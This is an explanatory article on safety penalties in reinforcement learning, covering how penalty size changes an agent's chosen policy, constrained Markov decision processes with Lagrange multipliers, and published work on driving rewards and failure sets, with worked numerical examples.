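# Penalties for harmful states and actions in reinforcement learning, and the difficulty of knowing in advance what is dangerous

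## What is a safety penalty?

A safety penalty is an amount that a designer subtracts from a learning program's reward when the program enters a harmful state or takes a harmful action. Designers use these penalties in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a reward (a number that scores the result), and shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. The reward covers only what somebody wrote into it, so a delivery robot rewarded for speed alone is not trained to slow down near a child. The simplest way to train it to do so is to subtract from its reward when it moves fast near one.

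### The parts of a reinforcement learning problem

The learner is called the agent, and everything it acts on is called the environment. At each step the environment is in some state s, which for a robot includes its position, its speed and the ground around it. The agent chooses an action a, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward r(s,a). This move, called a transition, may be partly random. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called its policy, usually written π. The whole setup is called a Markov decision process if the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history.

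The agent aims for a high return, the sum of its rewards over an episode (one run of the task from start to finish). Later rewards usually count for less because a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third of its full value.

Nearly every method also uses two other quantities. The value function V(s) is the expected return from following a policy from state s onwards. The Q-function Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy after that. An agent that knew the Q-function of the best possible policy could act optimally by picking the action with the highest Q-value in each state. A penalty therefore affects the agent's choices only by lowering the Q-values of the actions that lead to it.

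### Subtracting for harm

The penalised reward is

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) − p·1[harm]

where 1[harm] equals 1 on a step when a listed harm occurs and 0 on every other step, and p is the size of the penalty. *Enhanced Penalty-based Bidirectional Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) gives a driving example. A car earns 10 points for arriving and 5 for stopping at a red light; the designer then adds a charge of 20 for running one. The paper contrasts the explicit charge with merely withholding the 5 points, which it regards as too weak a discouragement. What changes at the light is the gap between the two choices, from 5 points to 25. A bonus of 25 for stopping would open the same gap, though it would also give the car a reason to go looking for red lights.

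A small example shows the effect of the size of p. A robot moves on a grid with two rows of four squares. It starts at the left end of the bottom row and has to reach the right end of that row. A glass cabinet runs along the two middle squares of the bottom row, and a wall separates the two rows except at the end columns. The robot therefore has two sensible routes. It can go straight past the cabinet in three moves, or go up, across and down in five. Each move gives a reward of −1, and arriving adds 10. Each time the robot leaves a square beside the cabinet, it has a 10% chance of breaking a glass, but it continues either way. We set γ to 1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

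On the short route, the robot earns 10 − 3 = 7 before any penalty. The route contains two risky moves, so the robot breaks 0.2 glasses per trip on average, and its expected return is 7 − 0.2p. On the long route, the robot earns 10 − 5 = 5 and breaks nothing.

| Penalty per broken glass | Short route | Long route | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 5 | short |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | short |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | either |
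| 20 | 3 | 5 | long |

The best route changes at p = 10. At p = 5, the designer penalizes breakage, but the best policy still breaks a glass on about one trip in five because saving two moves outweighs the expected penalty. If the chance of breakage were 1% per move instead of 10%, the best route would change only at p = 100.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) show the same reversal with only four states in *ROSARL*. An unsafe state is one move from the start, the goal is two moves away, and each move carries a penalty of 1. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is no larger than for an ordinary move, the best policy goes straight there, because that ends the episode with the smallest total penalty. Once the penalty for entering it exceeds 2, the best policy goes to the goal. They also trained an agent on a grid with lava, using penalties between 0 and 5. Small penalties produced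 policies that ended in the lava, and large ones made training take longer.

*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) describes two practices for applying a penalty. Designers either subtract a constant from the reward or replace that step's reward with the negative constant. If a harmful shortcut earns an agent 8 and the penalty is 5, subtraction still leaves the agent with a reward of 3 for that step, while replacement gives it −5.

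### What the penalty attaches to

A penalty on a state applies whenever the agent is there, however it arrived. Crossing a bad region can still be penalized differently from finishing in one. *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses several levels of penalty, each a fixed multiple of the one below. For example, if the penalty for an ordinary step is 0.1 and the multiple is 10, the penalty is 1 for crossing a bad region, 10 for crossing one of the worst regions or finishing in a bad one, and 100 for finishing in one of the worst. The paper acknowledges that nobody knows the right multiple in advance.

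Running a red light is a different type of harm, because neither being at the junction nor pressing the accelerator is harmful alone. The penalty has to attach to the combination of state and action. In the cabinet example, the designer could penalize every move past the cabinet, whether or not glass breaks. The short route would then earn 7 minus twice the penalty, and a penalty of only 1 would make the robot switch routes, because it would apply on every trip rather than one in five. However, the designer must know beforehand which moves are risky. A safety filter, a program that checks each proposed action and corrects the unsafe ones, can provide that knowledge. *Safety Filtering While Training* describes penalizing the agent in proportion to the size of the correction, so that the penalty applies to the proposed action before anything has gone wrong. According to the paper, this penalty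 alone encourages safe behaviour in training but does not enforce it.

Some harms depend on the whole trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in an episode. Ten unsafe steps in a row can be much worse than ten scattered ones, as when a motor overheats, but a fixed penalty per step gives the same total for both. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) proposes a measure for comparing training methods based on the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps. A designer could also penalise such runs during training, but would need to add a counter to the state because r′(s,a) depends only on the current state and action.

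### Three devices that are not penalties

The terminology for safety penalties is loose. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) gives "penalty functions" as another name for cost functions, but the two behave differently. Designers also use two other devices for the same purpose, and these behave differently again.

A cost is a measure of harm that the designer records separately from the reward. The agent maximises its return among policies whose expected total cost stays within a set limit. *CRAX* (2026), a set of simulated test environments, assigns costs for hitting obstacles, exceeding a speed, rising above a height, touching the ground with a restricted limb and leaving a permitted area. In the cabinet example, a limit of 0.1 broken glasses per trip rules out always taking the short route, however large the reward for reaching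 the goal, but still allows the robot to take it half the time. A robot that tosses a coin to choose its route breaks exactly 0.1 glasses per trip on average and earns 6, compared with 5 for the long route. The best policy therefore breaks as many glasses on average as the limit allows.

A penalty discourages harm even when the agent has plenty of its allowance left. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares this approach with one that takes the allowance into account. The first rule made every action less likely in proportion to its predicted cost. The second did so only for the part of the predicted cost that exceeded the remaining allowance. At the strength used in training, the second rule produced a return of 0.769, against 0.633 for the first, at a slightly lower cost (1.750 against 1.833). These results come from one small environment.

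The practical complaint about fixed penalties is that nobody can tell in advance how much harm an agent will do under a given penalty weight. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark in which agents act from camera images, tried four weights between 0.1 and 2 and got widely different combinations of reward and harm. In two of its tasks, the fixed penalty outperformed every other method that stayed within the allowed level of harm. But finding such a good weight took extensive trial and error, and the paper concludes that the method cannot meet a limit set in advance. Some methods therefore adjust the weight during training.

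The second device is to end the episode on failure. The agent receives no explicit penalty but loses any reward it would have collected afterwards, so the deterrent is only as strong as the reward still to come. Suppose a broken glass ends the robot's trip. The short route now reaches the goal 81% of the time in an average of 2.9 moves, for a return of 8.1 − 2.9 = 5.2. This is still more than the long route's 5, so the robot stays beside the cabinet. If the reward for reaching the goal is 20 instead of 10, the short route returns 13.3 and the long one 15, so the robot takes the detour. An explicit penalty would switch the route at p = 10 in both cases. If the rest of an episode would bring only negative rewards, termination gives the agent an incentive to fail early.

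*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2026) reports that a method for enforcing safety limits can also weaken penalties. The researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot with an arm, using a method that cuts off future reward with a probability δ that grows with the size of a violation. In practice, the method multiplies the whole reward, including any penalties, by 1 − δ. A penalty of 0.4 for heavy power use therefore falls to 0.2 when δ is one half and to zero when δ is 1. Motions that break a torque limit also tend to use a lot of power, so the penalty shrinks just when the robot misbehaves. To fix this, the researchers rewrote each penalty as a positive reward for the opposite behaviour, so that a violation can only reduce the return. Breaking a "hard" limit, such as by tipping past 90 degrees,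 sets δ to 1. For "soft" limits, such as a speed limit, δ is lower, and the researchers expect some violations to remain. In simulation, the robot broke no hard limit and spent up to ten times less time violating soft ones than a robot trained without limits.

The third device is to forbid the action. A mask sets the probability of listed actions to zero before the agent chooses, so the agent cannot take them, however large the reward. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, compared masks with penalties in a simple strategy game, where the invalid actions were against the rules rather than dangerous. Agents with a mask scored 40 on all four map sizes. Agents penalized for invalid actions matched that score on the smallest map, at one of the four penalty sizes tried, but scored 1 or less on the three larger maps. When Huang and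 Ontañón removed the mask after training, scores fell to between 17 and 34.

Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) found a much steeper fall in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*. They trained agents on Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, using masks that blocked invalid actions. The agents scored between 30 and 46 with the mask and −0.9 without it, because they had never needed to learn which actions were valid. Training the same network to predict valid actions, and using its predictions as the mask, brought the largest agent back to 43. These results depend on having a correct mask during training. A game's rules provide one, but no such mask exists for a public road, so a shield, a component that blocks actions it judges unsafe, has to work from an estimate.

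### The failure set and the point of no return

A designer can use any of these devices only after deciding which states are unacceptable. These states form the failure set, such as a car touching a pedestrian or a robot lying on its back. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, point out that the failure set never includes every dangerous state. A car that has not hit anyone may still be moving too fast and be too close to stop in time. They call such a state irrecoverable, meaning that it is outside the failure set but every possible sequence of actions from it leads to a state in the set.

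A car travelling at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second, needs 25 metres to stop. If a pedestrian is 15 metres ahead and there is no room to swerve, a collision is already unavoidable, although nothing on the designer's list has happened yet. At 10 metres per second the same car stops in just over 6 metres, so the same gap is safe. On ice, where the brakes might slow the car by only 2 metres per second every second, the faster car needs 100 metres. The designer can write down "collision" without any physics, but the boundary of the irrecoverable region depends on speed, brakes and road surface, so Thomas and colleagues ask the designer for only the failure set.

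They assume that failure follows within some fixed number of steps once the agent has entered an irrecoverable state. For the car, that limit is the time it takes to stop, here 2.5 seconds. The assumption matters because the agent receives the penalty at impact, after the last decision that could have prevented it. The penalty has to propagate back through the Q-function, from the collision to the late braking and then to the speed that left too little time to brake. Failure is also permanent in their formulation. The agent stays in the failed state, where it receives a fixed penalty on every later step and can earn no further reward.

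### Why the policy is a neural network

A table with one row per square could hold the cabinet robot's entire policy. The policy for the lunar robot of Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues takes in 261 numbers at each step, 187 of them heights of the surrounding terrain, and outputs target positions for 18 joints. Even if each input could take only two values, a table would need more than 10⁷⁸ rows. A robot could visit only a tiny fraction of them, and the rest would stay blank.

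A deep neural network replaces the table with a formula. It passes the inputs through several layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear step between layers, and the last layer gives the action. Training adjusts the weights so that actions that led to high returns become more likely. The same weights produce the output for every state, so adjusting them after one stumble also changes what the robot does on slopes where it has never stood. Researchers call this generalisation, and the robot needs it to cope with new ground.

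When training lowers an action's probability in one state, the change can spread to other states through the network's shared weights, and nobody chooses which ones. Zabounidis and colleagues followed the action "descend" in Craftax, which works only on a staircase. Agents trained without a mask to block invalid actions tried it elsewhere, and each failure lowered its probability everywhere, including on staircases. Within 50 million frames, its probability on a staircase had dropped from about 2% to below 0.01%, largely before the agents had met enough staircases to learn that it worked there. Their proof covers only a simplified network with fixed internal features, but they measured the same overlap between states in real networks. A penalty for harm spreads in the same way, so it can make an agent avoid an action where it is safe. In principle, a high probability learned for an action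 in safe states can also carry over to a dangerous state that resembles them.

In the cabinet example, a few lines of arithmetic gave the figure of 10, because the chance of breakage was known, breakage was the only harm, and there were two routes to check. A designer training a network with 261 inputs has none of these advantages. They still have to work out what to penalize, how much to subtract, and how sure they can be that the trained policy will then avoid harm.

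## How large must a penalty be?

A penalty makes the agent weigh the risk of an accident against extra return. Suppose an action gains the agent g in extra return before any penalty, has a probability q of causing an accident, and each accident incurs a penalty p. The expected gain is g − q·p, so an agent that maximises its expected return takes the action whenever g exceeds q·p. With g = 1 and p = 1,000, it accepts any accident probability below 0.001. The cabinet robot followed the same rule when it changed routes at p = 10.

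The rule applies to each gamble separately and does not limit the total number of accidents. With a penalty of 1,000 per accident, an agent that meets 10,000 gambles, each worth 1 with an accident probability of 0.0009, takes all of them. It gains 10,000, loses about 9,000 to penalties and causes about nine accidents. The optimiser has worked correctly, because the designer chose that penalty, which is equivalent to less than 17 hours if one unit of reward stands for a minute saved.

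To make the agent refuse every risk above q for a gain of g, the designer needs a penalty larger than g/q. For example, refusing a one-in-a-million risk for a gain of 1 requires a penalty of more than a million. If the environment offers arbitrarily small risks for the same gain, no finite penalty rules all of them out. Several proofs show that a finite penalty can be enough, but they assume either that the environment is deterministic or that the risks an agent can choose between have a minimum size.

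### The delay before failure

Thomas and colleagues take the first course. In their deterministic setting, an action either leads to failure or does not. C is the penalty on every step after failure, H is the longest possible delay between an irrecoverable state and failure, and ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max. Their lemma gives a value of C large enough to make every safe action better than every unsafe one.

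The proof compares the luckiest unsafe choice with the unluckiest safe one. At best, an unsafe action earns r_max for H steps and −C for ever after, which is worth

[r_max(1 − γ^H) − C·γ^H] / (1 − γ)

At worst, a safe action earns r_min for ever, which is worth r_min/(1 − γ). Requiring the first amount to be smaller than the second and rearranging gives

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

The best policy then never leaves the safe region. The required penalty varies greatly with γ and H, as these values for rewards between 0 and 1 show. The last column converts the unending series of penalties into an equivalent single penalty at the moment of failure.

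| γ | H | Weight left after H steps (γ^H) | C must exceed | Equivalent single payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.904 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 0.605 | 0.65 | 65 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.349 | 1.87 | 19 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 0.005 | 193 | 1,930 |

Discounting explains the gap between 0.11 and 193. With γ = 0.99, the ten steps before failure carry about 10% of the weight in the agent's return and the penalised steps carry the other 90%, so a small penalty on each of those steps outweighs ten steps of good rewards. With γ = 0.9, the 50 steps before failure carry 99.5% of the weight. The penalised steps carry only the remaining 0.5%, so the penalty on each must be about 193 times the best reward to offset the earlier rewards.

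Strictly, the exponent should be H + 1, because Thomas and colleagues count H from the irrecoverable state, and the action that leads into that state also earns a reward. This correction raises 0.11 to 0.12 and 193 to 215.

H counts decisions rather than seconds, so the required C depends on the control rate. The car that needed 2.5 seconds to stop has H = 25 if its policy acts ten times a second, and H = 250 if it acts a hundred times a second. At γ = 0.99, this raises the required C from 0.29 to 11.3. Raising γ to 0.999 along with the control rate brings the required C back down to 0.28.

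Shifting all the rewards also changes C. If they run from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1, the first row of the table requires 1.11 instead of 0.11. With a penalty of only 0.11 per step, an agent that otherwise receives −1 per step would get a higher return by entering the failed state.

The lemma gives a penalty that is sufficient but often larger than necessary, since few real choices are between the best possible unsafe path and the worst possible safe one. It also requires a value for H. Thomas and colleagues used γ = 0.99 and H = 10 in all their experiments and recomputed C from the highest and lowest rewards seen so far.

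### Why a larger penalty leaves the best policy unchanged

A designer who does not know H might choose a very large penalty. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, this does not harm the agent's performance on the task.

Their argument uses the viability kernel, the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. For the car approaching a pedestrian, the kernel contains every combination of speed and distance from which the car can still stop or swerve. Every state outside the kernel is either already a failure or inevitably leads to one. A value function is safe if all its optimal policies avoid failure from every state in the kernel and collect as much reward as any safe policy can.

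Outside the kernel, the agent fails within some maximum number of steps T, whatever it does. It incurs the penalty once, on failing, so discounting reduces the penalty to no less than γ^T of its full size. Raising the penalty therefore lowers the value of every state outside the kernel without limit. Inside the kernel, the agent always has a policy that never incurs the penalty, so the value of a state cannot fall below that policy's return. Above some finite penalty, every choice that leaves the kernel is worse than every choice that stays in it. An optimal policy that starts inside the kernel then never incurs the penalty, so raising it further changes nothing there.

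In discrete time the sufficient penalty is

p* = [ R_U·(1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in)/γ − V_min ] / γ^T

Here R_U is the highest reward available outside the kernel. R_out is the highest reward for an action that does not lead into the kernel, and R_in is the lowest reward for one that does. V_min is the lowest value of any state in the kernel under the best safe policy. Dividing by γ^T again makes the penalty grow exponentially with the delay.

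Massiani and colleagues consider a robot on a shelf. It loses 1 per second until it reaches the far end, five seconds away, but a badly designed reward gives it 1 per second while it falls off the near edge. Discounting reduces a reward by a factor of e, about 2.7, for each second of delay. The penalty for hitting the floor must exceed 4.4 if the fall takes one second, 39 if it takes three, and 295 if it takes five. Because the required penalty grows with the length of the fall, the researchers recommend that when one unrecoverable state leads to another, the designer penalise the earlier one, such as leaving the shelf.

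The task reward matters as much as the delay. In a second example, a crude model of a satellite fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range, and its thruster can push it inwards or outwards. Massiani and colleagues computed the required penalty for three versions of the reward, with γ = 0.6:

- A reward of 1 at the target orbit and 0 everywhere else required only a penalty above zero, because no path to failure collected anything that a safe path could not.
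- A reward of 1 for being near the target distance, at any speed, required 111. The satellite could collect it while passing through too fast to stop.
- A charge for high speed and for using the thruster required 136. It made some safe states expensive, so that failing could be the cheaper way out.

Designers often add intermediate rewards to help an agent learn, a practice called reward shaping. Shaping can also raise the penalty needed for safety, in these figures to more than a hundred times the reward.

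The conditions are restrictive. The rewards must be bounded, the dynamics deterministic, and the starting state inside the kernel. There must also be a single limit on the time to failure, which many smooth physical models lack. In the equations for a pencil balanced on its tip, for example, the time to fall grows without limit as the starting position approaches vertical. Massiani and colleagues reply that such delays often do not occur in practice, and that a model with discrete states can restore the limit.

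Even where the conditions hold, a designer can rarely compute the minimum penalty. The formula requires the longest delay before failure, the best reward outside the kernel and the value of the worst state inside it. To find these, the designer must locate the kernel, and could then forbid the actions that leave it instead of relying on a penalty. In general, the formula gives only an upper bound on the minimum, although it is exact for the robot on the shelf.

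Massiani and colleagues expect the result to hold under random disturbances if some policy can avoid failure under all of them. If no policy can, they expect penalties to harm performance on the task. A neural network uses the same weights to compute values inside and outside the kernel, so those values are no longer independent. They leave open whether any finite penalty is enough in that case.

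### The Minmax penalty

Nangue Tasse and colleagues allow for chance from the start. They look for the smallest penalty that makes the optimal policy as safe as the environment permits, regardless of the task's rewards. This Minmax penalty generalizes the threshold in their four-state example, and they estimate it from two properties of the environment.

The diameter D measures how long an episode can last. It is the greatest expected number of steps before the agent reaches an end state, among policies that eventually reach one. Controllability, written K here, measures how much the agent's choices affect its safety. It is the smallest non-zero difference that a change of policy makes to the probability of ending safely. The estimated penalty is

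D·(R_max − R_min) / K

This applies the rule g/q to the worst case. The numerator is roughly the most an agent could gain by accepting more risk, and K is the smallest increase in accident probability it could accept. If rewards run from −1 to 0, episodes last up to 20 steps and K is 0.1, the penalty is 200. If K is 0.001, the penalty is 20,000.

In their 2023 experiments, the agent estimated the penalty from the values it was learning instead of calculating D and K. On a grid with lava, a random action replaced the agent's own with a probability that the researchers varied from 0 to 0.5. With no randomness, a relatively small penalty kept failures to a minimum. As randomness increased, the agent learned a larger penalty and took longer, safer routes, but failures still rose because it started next to the lava.

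They also tested a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among hazards, and any collision ended the episode. Three comparison methods, two of them with a cost limit of zero, earned high returns but failed relatively often. The agent with the learned penalty failed far less often but earned lower returns, partly because the reward favoured driving straight towards the goal. The researchers describe its behaviour as very risk-averse. Their approach covered only harms that end the episode and treated them all as equally bad.

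The theory was less secure than the experiments. Nangue Tasse and colleagues claimed in a 2023 theorem that any penalty larger than the bound makes the optimal policy safe for every task, and any smaller one makes it unsafe for every task. A one-step example contradicts the claim about smaller penalties. In it, one action leads to a goal worth 0 and another to a hazard worth −0.5, and rewards may range from −1 to 0. The diameter and controllability are both 1, so the bound is 1. The penalty of 0.5 is below the bound, so the policy should be unsafe under the theorem, but the agent chooses the goal because 0 is more than −0.5. If the goal were worth −1, the agent would choose the hazard. A penalty below the bound can therefore fail on some tasks without failing on all of them.

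The claim about larger penalties also requires that the best task reward, R_max, is not negative. The last step of the proof assumes that an agent's total task reward can't exceed D × R_max, but when every step has a negative reward, an episode shorter than D steps can exceed it. If every move in the four-state example is worth −1, R_max equals R_min and the formula gives zero, although the agent avoids the hazard only if the penalty exceeds 2.

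In a later version, from 2024, the researchers replaced the exact bound with a lower and an upper one. They also stated that estimating the Minmax penalty accurately is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently for every large problem. Their code page kept the older description of a strict bound. In *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) use a simpler rule, in which the agent tracks the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state and uses the difference between them as the penalty. They report that this produces safe policies in complex simulated control tasks, with no extra settings to tune.

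The simpler rule has no equivalent of dividing by K, so it may set the penalty too low when an unsafe choice causes harm only occasionally. With accurate estimates, for example, the cabinet robot's best square is worth 9 and its worst 6, which gives a penalty of 3, but the robot doesn't change route until the penalty reaches 10. Poor estimates early in training could widen the range and raise the penalty, but it would reach the right level only by luck.

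### What published driving rewards accept

Every car on a public road carries some risk of a crash, so a penalty for collisions implies an acceptable crash rate. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) calculated that rate for a set of published reward functions by finding how many kilometres per collision a car must average for driving to earn as much as staying safely parked. If a car earns 1 point per kilometre, loses 100 for a collision and earns nothing while parked, the two are equal at one collision every 100 kilometres. For the car to stay parked unless it could average a million kilometres per collision, the penalty would have to be a million points.

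The study (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) compares the results with estimates for human drivers. The United States lets sober 16- and 17-year-olds drive but bans drunk driving, so the crash rates of sober and drunk drivers of that age give very rough bounds on what American society accepts. Under even the most cautious of the published reward functions, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers would still be acceptable, and all the others would allow even more crashes.

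These are not the crash rates of trained cars. Training under any of these reward functions still discourages collisions, because a car that crashes less but is otherwise identical scores higher. The low penalty matters when safety conflicts with another goal. A car that could save time by taking more risk would do so far too readily, and it would set off even if it could not drive safely at all.

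One argument for low penalties is that they let an inexperienced agent practise. If the penalty for every collision is very large, a car that has not yet learned to drive will learn to stay parked. Knox and colleagues accept that this happens but oppose lowering the penalty to prevent it. In their view, the true reward describes the task, which does not change with the agent's experience. They suggest starting from a reasonably good policy, or adding explicit temporary rewards for practice and removing them before training ends.

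Later work suggests that the design of driving rewards is still unsettled. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sort the terms in published driving rewards into safety, comfort, progress and traffic rules. They list as a limitation the way designers combine these terms into one number, a step that sets the size of the collision penalty. Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DriveVLM-RL*, report that designers still generally write driving rewards by hand, and that traditional rewards teach safety through a signal that records only whether a crash occurred.

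Huang and colleagues also show that an agent's safety need not depend on the collision penalty alone. During training, they used models that interpret both images and text to score how dangerous a scene looked, so the agent received a warning before any impact. When they removed the explicit collision penalty in a simulator, the agent still kept its collision rate low, and it hit pedestrians and other vulnerable road users less often than agents trained with any other method they compared. Someone auditing only the collision term would have given this reward function the lowest possible rating. Without the penalty, the agent's safety depends on how well the scores reflect real danger, which is harder to check than a single number.

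### When the penalty is too large

Massiani and colleagues proved that a larger penalty leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but an agent still has to learn that policy. Suppose that arriving earns a reward of 10, a crash ends the trip with a penalty of 1,000, and standing still earns nothing. A beginner that crashes on half its trips has an expected return of −495 per trip, while a skilled driver that crashes on one trip in 1,000 has an expected return of about 9. Driving is better than standing still only if the crash rate is below about 1%. Until the agent reaches that rate, it learns from its attempts that moving is a mistake. If it stops trying, it collects no more evidence about driving, so its estimate never improves.

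With a penalty of 20, the same beginner loses 5 per trip on average, and driving becomes worthwhile once it crashes on fewer than a third of its trips, which is much easier to reach by trial and error. But the smaller penalty also makes the trained driver accept far greater risks, so Knox and colleagues want any reduction to be temporary.

Sometimes doing nothing is the best policy under the penalty. If even a perfect driver would crash on one trip in 1,000, a penalty above about 10,000 makes every trip a loss. More training cannot help, because the designer has set a penalty that makes staying parked better than even perfect driving. Penalizing the agent for standing still gets it moving, but also lowers the value of safe states. As in the satellite example, this can mean that a larger failure penalty is needed to keep failure from becoming the better option.

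A very large penalty also makes the values harder for a neural network to learn. Suppose that some actions are worth about −1,000, while two safe routes are worth 7 and 5. An error of 1% on the bad actions is 10 points, five times the difference between the routes. Most training methods minimise the squared error, so the 10-point error adds 100 to the loss, while mistaking a 7 for a 5 adds only 4. Training therefore mostly reduces errors in the values of the bad actions, and the network learns slowly which safe route is better. Rare, very large penalties also make the training signal noisier.

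Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, even though their theorem also holds for any larger one. Designers can seldom calculate this penalty, so some algorithms start with a small one and adjust it during training.

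## Can training find the right penalty from a limit on harm?

Naming a tolerable amount of harm is often easier than choosing a penalty for each unit of it. A warehouse manager may not know how many minutes of faster delivery would justify a broken glass, but may be quite sure that one breakage a week is acceptable. An algorithm can then search for the penalty that keeps the robot to that rate.

Eitan Altman set out the formal version of this problem in his 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost and a cost limit, d, to an ordinary decision problem. If J_R(π) is the expected return of a policy π and J_C(π) is its expected total cost, the task is to

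maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

A designer can add further costs, each with its own limit.

### The training loop

Most algorithms for this problem turn the limit back into a penalty, using a formula called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ·(J_C(π) − d)

The number λ is the Lagrange multiplier, which can't be negative. It is the price, in units of reward, of one unit of cost. While λ stays fixed, the term λ·d is the same for every policy, so maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λ·c, where c is the cost of the step. The difference from a fixed penalty is that the algorithm sets λ itself. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, describe a loop with four steps:

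1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes, recording reward and cost separately.
2. Average the cost per episode and subtract the limit.
3. Raise λ if the result is positive and lower it if the result is negative, by the rule λ ← max(0, λ + η·(J_C − d)), where η is a small step size.
4. Adjust the policy slightly towards a higher return minus λ times the cost, and start again.

With a limit of 25, an average cost of 45 and η = 0.01, the third step adds 0.2 to λ. If the next batch has an average cost of 20, the same step subtracts 0.05.

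Stooke and colleagues train separate networks to predict future reward and future cost, because a single network that predicted r − λ·c would be out of date every time the multiplier λ changed. They also divide the whole objective by 1 + λ so that a large λ doesn't produce very large changes to the policy.

### A fast policy and a slow one

Suppose a delivery robot can choose between two policies. The fast policy has a return of 10 and a cost of 30 per trip, and the slow policy has a return of 6 and a cost of 5 per trip. The limit on cost is 25 per trip. The table gives each policy's score, which is its return minus λ times its cost. The last column gives the highest value of L for each λ, which is the higher of the two scores plus 25λ.

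| λ | Fast (10 − 30λ) | Slow (6 − 5λ) | Choice | Cost per trip | Highest L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | fast | 30 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 5.5 | fast | 30 | 9.5 |
| 0.16 | 5.2 | 5.2 | either | 5 or 30 | 9.2 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 5 | slow | 5 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 4.5 | slow | 5 | 12 |

When λ is below 0.16, the robot always drives fast and breaks the limit, and when λ is above 0.16, it always drives slowly and uses only a fifth of its allowance. No fixed penalty makes it aim for a cost of 25.

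As with the cabinet robot, mixing the policies makes the best use of the allowance. If the robot chooses at random before each trip and drives fast 80% of the time, its average cost is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 5 = 25 and its average return is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2. This return equals the lowest number in the last column, and the equality follows from a theorem.

### Why the two numbers agree

For any λ, the highest value of L is at least the best return within the limit. A policy that keeps to the limit has J_C − d ≤ 0, so subtracting λ times that amount cannot lower its score. Each row of the table therefore gives an upper bound on the best return within the limit, and the tightest bound is 9.2. The duality gap is the difference between the tightest bound and that best return. Here it is zero, because the 80/20 mixture reaches 9.2. If the robot had to pick one policy and keep it, the best return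 within the limit would be 6 and the gap would be 3.2.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that the gap is always zero if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy stays strictly below every limit, as the slow policy does in the example. Their proof describes each policy by the share of discounted time it spends on each combination of state and action. Any weighted average of two such descriptions describes a third policy, which randomises its actions in each state. Return and cost are both weighted sums of these shares, so an 80/20 average of the shares gives the same average of the returns and of the costs. A plot of the best return against the limit therefore has no dents that the multiplier method would miss.

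The result is useful because the search for λ is easy. The highest value of L is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of λ, so repeated steps downhill lead to the bottom. The update rule in the training loop takes such a step. Finding the best policy for each λ is harder.

The theorem is slightly weaker for neural networks. Paternain and colleagues let ε measure how far the network's action probabilities may be from those of the policy it approximates, and show that the gap is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ). With rewards and costs of up to 1 per step, a multiplier of 0.16, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the gap is at most about 0.12. But they add that most networks in use can't approximate every policy, because they output only an average action and perhaps a spread around it. A steering network of that kind can't represent a policy of passing the pole on the left half the time and on the right the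 other half, and its average action would be to drive into the pole.

The gap can also reappear when the designer is unsure how the environment behaves. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the policy must stay within its limit under the worst case in a range of transition probabilities. The gap in this example is positive unless the range shrinks to a single value.

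### The right multiplier does not settle the policy

A designer who knew that λ should be 0.16 still would not know how the robot should drive, because at that value always driving fast, always driving slowly and every mixture of the two score 5.2. The same λ is correct for every limit between 5 and 30, since each extra unit of allowed cost raises the best possible return by 0.16 throughout that range.

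*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a small problem with the same difficulty. An agent moves between a base and two regions, and it must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much as possible at the base. Choosing at random between the two available moves at every step solves the problem exactly. But no fixed weights on the regions lead an agent to that policy. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, the most that the map allows. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in that region forever. If both are exactly 1, every policy scores the same.

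They expect such ties to be common. An ordinary decision problem always has a non-random best policy, but a constrained one often requires randomness. Whenever the constrained optimum is random, at least one non-random policy must tie with it at the correct multiplier.

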